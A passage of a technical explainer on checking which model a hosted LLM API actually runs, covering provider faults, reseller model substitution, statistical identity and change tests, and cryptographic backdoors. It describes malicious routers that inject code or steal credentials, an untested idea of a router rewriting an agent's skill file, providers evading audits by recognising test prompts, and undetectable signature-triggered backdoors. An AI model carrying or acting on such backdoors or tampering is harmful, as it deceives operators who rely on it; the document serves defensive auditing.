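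OWASP also warns against automatically feeding an agent's own output back into its trusted memory. The invoice operator's nightly cycle does something very similar with skills, since the agent wrote much of every trace that the optimizer reads. The operator can't follow that advice fully without giving up the cycle, but it can require evidence from outside the agent before a lesson becomes permanent, such as an accountant's confirmation that the client paid the right supplier.

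## Why a model behind an API cannot be checked like a file

Suppose the invoice operator's log is intact, the code is correctly signed and a reviewer has approved the new skill, but the agent still starts approving invoices it should have held. The operator now has good reason to suspect the hosted model, but has no model file to examine.

### A downloaded model and a rented one

Some companies publish their models' weights, so an operator can download them and run the model on its own machines. The operator can hash the files and compare the result with the value the publisher posted. It can repeat this check every night before the improvement code runs, and it can keep the files for as long as it likes.

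A matching hash shows that the operator has the weights the publisher approved, but not that those weights were clean. If someone poisoned the training data before the publisher calculated the hash, any resulting backdoor is in every copy that matches the hash. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that models from public collections such as Hugging Face can contain such backdoors. An ordinary malware scan probably wouldn't find one because, as *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) explains, this kind of attack changes what the model does instead of adding a malicious program.

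A customer who rents a model through an API can't do even this limited check. The endpoint returns text, a model name and a count of the tokens used, and whoever runs the endpoint chooses the name. Even if the provider published a hash of its weights, the customer would have no copy of the weights to check against it.

### What providers promise

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that, since the Claude 4.6 generation, each model ID has referred to one fixed set of weights, and that an updated version gets a new ID. Earlier models have dated IDs as well as shorter aliases, which move to the newest dated version. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved an alias within a week of a release and recommended dated versions for live products.

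OpenAI also offers dated versions. *Backward compatibility*, a copy of its compatibility statement, warns that the same prompt may work differently between versions, and advises customers to keep to one version and test their applications. Customers who use an undated model name may get new behaviour without changing anything. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API.

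| What the customer gets | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model ID from Anthropic | The same weights for as long as the ID exists | Safety filters, routing and the code that picks words can change |
| An alias | The newest version of a model | Behaviour can change on the day the alias moves |
| OpenAI's system fingerprint | A way to notice changes in the backend configuration | Which part changed, and whether the change matters |
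| A retirement notice | Usually between 60 days and six months to switch | The old model becomes unavailable for comparison |

The most important exception is in the first row. Anthropic says that updates to the systems around a model sometimes change its behaviour slightly, and that these updates are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model ID starts to behave differently. An operator can therefore choose a fixed ID, as Anthropic advises, and still see the agent's behaviour change.

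The fingerprint in the third row is a short code that comes with some of OpenAI's answers. Customers can use it with a seed, a number meant to make the model's random choices repeatable. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says answers will mostly be identical when the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* describes the same two features on Azure, also without guaranteeing identical answers.

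These codes may be less useful in practice. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a customer reports getting two different fingerprints in four calls to the same older model. An operator who logged these fingerprints would see frequent changes that might only mean its requests had reached differently configured servers. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, another customer notes that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and doesn't offer it in the newer one.

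Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It can also retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. The dated August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Requests to the model fail after that.

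### Why answers vary when nothing has changed

A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then usually choosing one at random. If it gives "hold" a probability of 55% and "pay" 45%, two identical requests can easily get opposite answers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* tells customers to expect outputs to differ between requests by default.

Always choosing the most probable token removes most, but not all, of this variation. Servers save time by processing requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. The order matters because computers round. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to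 1.01. A real chip's rounding errors are far smaller, but they can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks as most probable, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

The hardware can also differ. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on each. Responses can be equally good without having identical text.

One changed answer is therefore almost no evidence that the model has changed. The operator has to compare how often a given behavior appears across many answers.

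### Changes a provider can make

Besides changing the weights, a provider can add hidden instructions before the customer's prompt or change a filter that blocks certain requests and answers. It could do either without renaming the model. A looser filter would let more unsafe answers through, while a stricter one might stop the invoice agent from reading a legitimate invoice for chemicals.

A provider could also send some requests to a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that this could save money or relieve an overloaded server. The replacement might be a smaller model or a quantized copy of the same one, which stores the weights less precisely and so needs less memory. Cai and colleagues describe an incentive and don't claim to have caught a major provider doing this. Anthropic has stated that it never reduces quality because of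 demand or server load.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Faults in the software that runs the model can also change its behaviour. Between August and September 2025, three such faults made some of Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for much longer prompts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one of their requests reached the wrong server, later ones tended to go to the same server.

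Starting on August 25, a faulty setting on Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed an older compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token. The bug depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and saw signs of it in Opus 3. Anthropic couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

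Anthropic has the weights, the code and the servers, but still took weeks to work out what was wrong. Its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

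A customer would have had much less evidence. Amazon's service never misrouted more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the second and third faults didn't affect outside platforms. Two operators using the same model through different companies could have reached opposite conclusions, each correct about its own traffic. A hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed these faults, because they were in the software and settings around the weights.

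### What resellers deliver

Many customers buy access through a reseller. They may want a lower price, a payment method the provider doesn't accept, or a model that isn't available in their country. The reseller receives each request, decides where to send it and returns an answer.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that hadn't documented where their answers came from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The study tested three of the services in detail, covering 24 combinations of service and model. In 11 of these, a test that identifies models by their style of answering matched the output to a different model from the one advertised. For instance, requests for GPT-5 sometimes got answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

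Some of these mismatches may be errors in the test. In four of the 11, the test identified a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap. The test wrongly flagged about 3% of the honest endpoints that the team had set up itself. That rate is too low to explain 11 mismatches, although the real services may have been harder to identify.

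The largest loss of accuracy was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The identification test nevertheless matched the model at all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but changed settings or added instructions could explain it. An operator who confirmed that the right model was running might therefore still get much worse answers.

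Resold models also scored differently on safety tests. On one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash's harmfulness score was 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. On another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one reseller. An operator who tested a new prompt through a reseller might get a reassuring result that didn't apply to the official model.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models at 20 resellers. They sent the same factual and reasoning questions to each reseller and to the official API, then compared accuracy. Their rules flagged a difference for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 at seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This is weak evidence that price indicates quality, because a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time even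 if price made no difference. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

The team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model. Nine were flagged both times, and seven were flagged only once. At one full-price reseller, Astra had been slightly more accurate than the official version but was now 25 points less accurate. It sometimes answered that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This is consistent with the reseller having begun to send part of its traffic to an older model. Wu and colleagues don't claim to know which model it was.

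They also found possible signs of hidden instructions. For a question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, three resellers reported about 4,400. The resellers might have added a long system prompt to every request or inflated the count. Hidden instructions can matter. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the team removed an instruction about refusing, although the pilot didn't isolate the cause.

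Four resellers returned tool calls even though the team had switched tools off. One service accounted for 24 of the 30 cases, and none recurred in the second round. The invoice operator's own code should therefore reject any tool call that the agent isn't allowed to make.

### Routers that alter traffic

A router is a service that forwards requests to several providers through one address. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that developers use routers to manage their keys, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails. The encrypted connection ends at the router, which reads the text and opens a new connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a malicious router can therefore rewrite a tool call, wait for a trigger before acting, or copy secrets. It proposes attested hardware that makes the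 text inaccessible to the router's operator.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones added malicious code to the answers. Two routers used triggers or similar methods to avoid detection, 17 touched Amazon credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned.

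Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers. The two results are compatible. Most of the routers Liu and colleagues tested were free, and only about 2% of all those tested added code. At that rate, a sample of 20 services, the number Wu and colleagues tested, would have about a 65% chance of including none that did. Collecting more answers from the same 20 services wouldn't change that. Wu and colleagues also sent simple, standalone requests without secrets or working tools, which might not have triggered a router that adds code only when a request gives it more to exploit.

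An honest router can also pass requests to a less honest service, or leak them through poor security. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured decoys to study this. The traffic that reached them exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex.

The nightly improvement run would be an attractive target for a router. The router would have to alter hundreds of answers to change what the agent does all day, but it might be able to change the skill by adding one sentence to one answer from the optimizer model. That answer is easy to recognize because the improvement code sends the same instructions every night. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but a router that can rewrite a tool call can presumably rewrite a skill file too.

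### A rise from 2% to 6%

Suppose a new prompt goes live on Tuesday morning, and the share of unsafe answers rises from 2% on Monday to 6%. The new prompt could have caused the rise, but so could a change to the model on the same day. Here, "the model" means everything behind the endpoint, including the filters and the routing. Testing both prompts with both versions of the model would separate the possible causes.

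| Cause of the rise | Old prompt, Monday's model | New prompt, Monday's model | Old prompt, Tuesday's model | New prompt, Tuesday's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| The model alone | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Half from each | 2% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Only the two together | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |

Before any extra tests, the operator knows only the first and last percentages in each row, which are the same whatever the cause. If a is the rate for the new prompt with Monday's model and b is the rate for the old prompt with Tuesday's model, the rise of four points divides into three parts:

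4 = (a − 2) + (b − 2) + (8 − a − b)

The first part is the effect of the prompt alone, the second is the effect of the model alone, and the third is any effect that appears only when the two combine.

The operator can measure b on Tuesday by running the old prompt again, but it may have no way to measure a. If it used an alias that now points to a different version, and the old version is retired or has no ID of its own, it can no longer run Monday's model. If it used a fixed ID, it can still request Monday's weights, but not Monday's filters, routing or sampling code.

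If b is 6%, the change in the model was enough to cause the rise, and restoring the old prompt won't help. If b is 2%, restoring the old prompt should bring the rate back down, but the operator still can't tell the first row of the table from the last. In the first row, the new prompt would have been harmful on Monday too, so the operator should look for poisoned sessions or altered code. In the last row, the log and the code may be clean, and a reasonable new instruction may have worked badly with a model that changed overnight.

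These comparisons also need enough data. With 100 requests for each combination, a gap as large as two unsafe answers versus six would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 6%, the operator needs roughly 380 requests for each combination. The operator should use the same requests every time, because clerks may ask harder questions on some days than on others.

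### What daily runs recover

An operator can prepare for this problem by running the same prompt on the same 400 requests every day. For the invoice operator, that adds two thirds to its normal traffic of 600 sessions. On Tuesday, the daily run supplies b automatically. It also shows how much the rate varies in an ordinary week and roughly when a change began. If the fixed prompt's rate jumps to 6% on Tuesday, and the operator's tools and test code are unchanged, the cause is probably outside the operator's files.

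Daily runs of the old prompt don't supply a, the new prompt's result on Monday. The operator can get it by testing the new prompt on the same 400 requests on Monday, before it goes live. Repeating the test on Tuesday would complete the four results, provided the model didn't change between Monday's two tests. This is a good reason to test a revision at least a day before release, even if the first test looks fine.

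Even with four clear results, the operator can't tell what changed behind the endpoint, because new weights, a looser filter or a dishonest router could each produce the same jump. Statistical tests of the model's identity may narrow the possibilities, but the Gemini results show that the expected model can still give incorrect answers.

A test may miss a rare fault. Anthropic's first routing fault sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, so it would have affected about three requests in a test of 400 on average, and a particular customer might have had none. If all three answers had become unsafe, the rate of unsafe answers would have risen by less than one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The test requests also have to resemble real work, because short questions won't reveal a fault that appears only in long sessions.

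A dishonest provider or router could also learn to recognize the test. Cai and colleagues describe a service that compares each request with a list of known test prompts, sends those to the advertised model and sends everything else to a cheaper one. A batch of 400 identical requests that arrives every morning would be easy to spot. The operator can make the tests harder to recognize by scattering them through the day and changing details such as invoice numbers and supplier names. But if the operator changes too much, a different result could come from the questions rather than the model.

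### When the same model also judges and rewrites

The example so far assumes an accurate count of unsafe answers. Many operators use a language model to judge which answers are unsafe, often the same model that wrote them. If that model changes, it could judge more strictly, and the reported rate could rise from 2% to 6% even though the agent's answers were no worse than before.

The operator can check whether the judge has changed if it kept Monday's answers, because stored text doesn't change. Suppose Monday's judge marked eight of 400 answers as unsafe, and the operator gives the same answers to Tuesday's judge. If Tuesday's judge marks about 24 of them, the judge has changed. If it still marks about eight, the agent's answers have probably become worse.

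A more lenient judge is more dangerous because it may prevent any alarm. If the changed model approves false invoices more readily and also rates those approvals as correct, the reported rate could stay at 2% while the real rate rises. The same model may then rewrite the skill that night, as in the SkillClaw experiments, and treat the approvals as successes worth repeating. Regrading old answers would reveal a lenient judge only if they included enough unsafe ones, so the operator should add known bad answers to the set.

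The operator can get a second opinion from a judge model from a different provider. It can also have people grade a small sample, which gives it a check that doesn't depend on any endpoint. The second judge helps less if the operator reaches it through the same router, because a malicious router could alter the agent's answers, the optimizer's revisions and both judges' scores.

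## Testing from outside which model is answering

An operator who can't inspect a model can still collect its answers and compare them with answers from a source it trusts. A model answers the same question differently from one request to the next, so the comparison is between two distributions, meaning how often each possible answer occurs. Cai and colleagues test this hypothesis:

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x

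P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the endpoint does. The operator samples answers from both to test the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. If the samples differ by more than chance would explain, the operator rejects the hypothesis. If they don't, the models may be the same, or the operator may have collected too few answers to detect a difference.

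### Where the trusted answers come from

An operator can generate as many trusted answers as it likes by running its own copy of an open model, but it can't do this with a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5. A customer of a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the provider's official API, assuming that the API runs the advertised model. A customer who buys directly from the provider can compare the endpoint's answers only with its earlier ones, which can show that the endpoint has changed but not that it ever ran the advertised model.

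The settings have to match too, especially the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Even then, the operator can't rely on checking for identical text. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with random token selection turned off, and the answers from API services never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

### Asking for a name and recognizing a style

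The simplest test is to ask the endpoint which model it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open models 500 times each, and the answers gave at most the model's family and developer. Fewer than 5% of the answers about size or compression were right, so this test would not detect a provider replacing a large model with a small one from the same family. A hidden system prompt telling the model to claim another name also made the answers much less accurate, although some models occasionally contradicted the prompt.

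A text classifier is a program trained on labelled answers from several models to guess which one wrote a new answer. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, classifiers were correct about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models from one series. Cai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the provider serves a quantized (compressed) copy of the right model. They took four open models, compressed each in two ways, and trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version. The 32 accuracy scores ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, where guessing would give 50%.

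Exam scores hardly help identify the model either. The original Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a compressed copy scored 77.8%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting could attribute a somewhat larger gap to it.

### Measuring the distance between two samples

*Model equality testing* compares the two sets of answers directly. The method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

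MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from source P, y and y′ are two answers from source Q, and E means the average. The kernel k scores how similar two answers are. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the terms cancel to zero.

The simplest kernel gives 1 to two matching answers and 0 to any others. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tools an agent chooses. Suppose the invoice operator asks a trusted copy and the endpoint ten times each whether to hold or pay a borderline invoice. The trusted copy returns "hold" eight times and the endpoint returns it twice. Two answers drawn from the trusted copy's ten match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, as do two drawn from the endpoint's ten. One answer from each source matches with probability 2 ×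 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. So MMD² is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72.

To find out whether 0.72 is large, the operator runs a permutation test. The operator mixes the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates MMD² again. If the source made no difference, the real split should look like a typical random one. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 4,252 (2.3%) give 0.72 or more. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the operator would conclude that the sources differ. With five answers from each source, split four to one and one to four, MMD² would again be 0.72, but 21% of random splits would give a value at least that high, so the result would be weak evidence of a difference.

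Longer answers almost never match exactly, so a test that counted only exact matches would need a very large sample. *Model Equality Testing* therefore favours kernels that measure partial similarity, such as one that counts the positions where two answers agree.

### Compressed copies and mixed traffic

Cai and colleagues tried this test on models compressed to 8 bits per weight, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia in several languages and answers of up to 50 tokens. They measured its power, the share of repeated trials in which it correctly finds a difference. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when the compressed copy wrote every answer. At a 5% threshold, the test would flag an honest endpoint about as often as it usually flagged the compressed copy.

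The test worked better on larger models, but its power also fell to about 5% when the compressed copy wrote only 20% of the answers. Mixing is so effective because substituting a share s of the traffic shrinks the gap between the two distributions to s times its full size, and MMD² to s² times. In the invoice example, substituting 20% of the traffic would lower the share of "hold" answers from 80% to 68%. MMD² would be about 0.03, compared with 0.72 under full substitution, and the operator would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the change.

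False alarms are a problem too. Cai and colleagues point out that the distance can be large even when a reputable provider serves the right model, because providers run it with different software.

### Ranking each answer

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make better use of each request by relying on a trusted local copy. For each prompt, the operator collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. The operator then uses the local copy to rank each token in every answer by how likely it was to come next, and scores the answer by averaging the logarithms of those ranks. A four-token answer with ranks of 1, 1, 4 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.52.

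The operator then works out what share of the 100 trusted answers scored lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, this share, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 100 prompts should put about ten values in each tenth of the range. If the endpoint runs a model that often chooses words the local copy considers unlikely, the values will bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures any such unevenness:

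ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that value would fall if the values were evenly spaced.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with MMD, allowing each test 100 requests to the endpoint. The table shows each test's power, averaged over shares of substituted traffic from 0% to 100%. A test that raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

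| What the endpoint substituted | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden prompt to ignore its safety rules | 0.892 to 0.895 | 0.766 to 0.802 |
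| Gemma-2-9B with such a prompt | 0.858 to 0.893 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

The rank-based test is usually better, but it doesn't solve the problem of 8-bit copies. It is much more useful for detecting hidden instructions, which matter more to an operator worried about tampering. It also detected fine-tuning after one pass through 500 examples.

On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another, compared with 9% for the same model on a different chip. The result doesn't show whether those providers had compressed the model or configured it differently. In another case, MMD flagged Mistral-7B in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%. The rank-based test had flagged the model in only 19% of trials.

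This test needs the model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this test and MMD with stricter checks in which both sides use the same random seed, but the stricter checks need the provider's help.

### Who still returns token probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities are far more informative than the text alone. If a change lowers the probability of "hold" from 55% to 54%, an operator counting answers would need tens of thousands of them to be reasonably sure, but the probabilities could reveal the change in a few requests. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log probabilities the strongest software method, although the values also vary slightly with the chips and software running the model.

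In their list of providers, from March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 tokens with their probabilities, Google's Vertex AI returned five, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, later tried every endpoint on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned probabilities, including all the available xAI models and several of OpenAI's.

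Such lists go out of date quickly. Cai and colleagues recorded that the provider Nebius returned no probabilities, but the later study used probabilities to monitor 36 Nebius endpoints. Both counts also predate the newest models, so an operator should test its own endpoint, which takes a single request.

### Cheap tests for a change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used the probabilities to watch for changes. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities returned. It averages each token's log probability over an earlier and a later batch of requests, then measures the gap between the averages. A permutation test shows whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Checking every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for MMD. In tests on open models that the team had altered, the program could detect a single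 step of fine-tuning.

The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for probabilities in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method, B3IT, looks for prompts where the model's two likeliest tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, rounding differences make the endpoint return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Almost any small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then keeps returning the same token. They proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied prompts, while the signal from any other prompt disappears.

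B3IT finds tied prompts by sending short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later sends each prompt three more times. An unchanged endpoint that splits evenly between two tokens will give the same token all three times on a quarter of prompts, but will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that reads only text cost $67 and was slightly less accurate.

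The team found tied prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. All 131 endpoints were cheap, so the results may not carry over to the expensive models that many agents use.

A one-token test can miss a change that affects only some requests, such as a new filter for chemical invoices. It also can't distinguish a harmless software update from a new model. It probably works best as an alarm that prompts the operator to run a fuller comparison on realistic invoices.

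### Resellers and partial substitution

*KBF* (2026) compares resellers of closed models with the official API, using questions near the edge of a model's knowledge. It chooses questions that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. On 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 simulated or real substitutions that would have saved the reseller money, and it wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

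*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the mixing that defeats MMD. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A different temperature or software setting should make the whole batch a little more surprising, so the test first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that still look unusual. If a cheap model wrote five answers in 100, the average would barely move, but those five might stand out. The company reports that its method works better than adapted versions of MMD and the rank-based test, though independent tests would make that claim more convincing.

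### A provider that agrees to be checked

Some providers show a short summary of a model's reasoning alongside its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a hidden statistical mark in that summary in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. An outside auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count these words to check whether a summary fits the advertised model.

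With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the SumMark method detected a different model in 99.9% of cases on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The best ordinary text classifier detected 87%, 54% and 75%. These tests used small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. SumMark also flagged compressed copies of three of the four models at least 91% of the time, but it flagged the 8-bit copy of the smallest model between 4% and 45% of the time.

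Rewriting the summaries reduced SumMark's detection on mathematics to 79% on average. Summaries from another model trained to imitate the marked ones passed up to 63% of the time. Because SumMark tests only the summary, a provider can evade it even more simply by having the right model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. SumMark is therefore more useful to a provider that wants to show it is honest than to an operator trying to catch a dishonest one.

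### How a provider can spot a test

Cai and colleagues explain that a dishonest provider can detect known test prompts and requests that resemble them, send both to the genuine model, and return genuine token probabilities. If the provider sees a customer repeating prompts, it can temporarily send fewer of that customer's requests to the substitute model.

Many of the tests above are easy to recognize. Few ordinary customers ask an endpoint its name or send it the letter "x" every hour, and MMD usually needs several answers to the same prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that faking stable answers could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would badly damage a provider's reputation if anyone found out. This argument is much less reassuring for an anonymous reseller than for a large company.

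The rank-based test is harder for a provider to spot because it sends each prompt once and can use ordinary requests. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider might route any prompt likely to produce an unusual score to the genuine model.

An operator using an open-weight model could run the rank-based test without sending any test requests. Its log already contains prompts and the endpoint's answers, so it could take 100 of those prompts and generate the trusted answers on a local copy of the model. The provider could not recognize the test, because it would have answered the prompts before anyone chose them. This requires an intact log and a record of the settings. It should work in principle, but Zhu and colleagues tested answers of at most 30 tokens, not long agent sessions.

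A provider can also make testing harder by returning less information. After researchers used one API setting to reconstruct a model's internal token scores, several large providers removed or restricted that setting. They had a legitimate reason to protect their models, but customers also lost evidence about which model was answering. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests there more expensive.

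### The same model can still have a backdoor

Operators need to keep three questions apart.

| Question | What the operator can compare | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the advertised model? | The endpoint's answers and a trusted source's answers | The trusted source may have the same backdoor |
| Has it changed? | Today's answers and earlier ones | It may have been the wrong model from the start |
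| Is it free of backdoors? | Answers with and without suspected triggers | The operator may not have tried the real trigger |

Even a trusted source known to be clean doesn't settle the third question. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoored classifier can be practically impossible to tell from a clean one by testing its answers. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature made with a private key. If small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid signature, the classifier reverses its decision. On every other application it behaves like the clean version.

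The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that nobody can forge a signature without the key. Banks and software companies already rely on the second assumption. If both hold, a tester who can query the clean and the backdoored classifier as often as is practical can't find an input on which they differ. Seeing some working triggers doesn't help the tester make a new one.

An endpoint with such a backdoor would therefore pass every comparison of its answers with those of a clean copy. Enough random tests will find a trigger that is merely rare, but no practical number of tests will produce a valid signature by chance.

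The proof covers classifiers, and it doesn't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial language model. Someone who added a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning would shift the model's probabilities, and a sensitive change test might detect the shift. The operator would then know that something had changed, but not that the change was a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that a tester can't detect even with the full weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This second result assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them used in modern cryptography, are too hard to solve. It applies to two simple kinds of model, not to the much larger networks behind today's chatbots.

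*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison training labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy. The model has to learn the rule for recognizing triggers from the poisoned examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

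This limits what a clerk could do by poisoning a fine-tuning set, but it does little for the customer of a hosted model. The proof assumes that the defender already has the weights, details of the training procedure and labelled examples of the trigger, and an API customer normally has none of these.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input so that a delicate trigger no longer works. They warn that an attacker who knows the noise can design around it. The invoice operator could similarly remove every field the agent doesn't need before the invoice reaches the model, but an attacker who knew which fields remained could put the trigger in one of them.

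## Hardware and cryptographic proof of which model ran

Statistical tests can show that an endpoint probably runs the right model, but they don't show the operator what is on the server. A cooperating provider can offer better evidence by running the model on a processor that signs a description of the software it has loaded, or by attaching to each answer a mathematical proof of which model produced it. Someone who has the weights can also rerun part of the computation and compare the results.

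### Attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. For a language model, it has to cover both the server's main processor and the GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about the software it is running.

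1. The manufacturer fuses a private signing key into each chip, where software can't read it.
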